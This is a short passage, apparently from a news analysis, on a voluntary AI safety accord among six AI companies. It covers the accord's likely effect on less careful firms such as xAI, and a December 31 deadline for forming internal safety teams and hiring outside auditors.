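The accord could still narrow the differences between companies. The leaders already have safety teams and work with outside testers, so they would have to change less than xAI would. If all six companies kept their promises, the least careful ones would become more careful and move closer to the others. That would also weaken the excuse that acting alone puts a careful company at too great a disadvantage.

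The White House said on December 3 that the signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. That deadline is a first test, and xAI has more to do to meet it than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because the index's reviewers found no evidence in June that xAI had a meaningful safety team.
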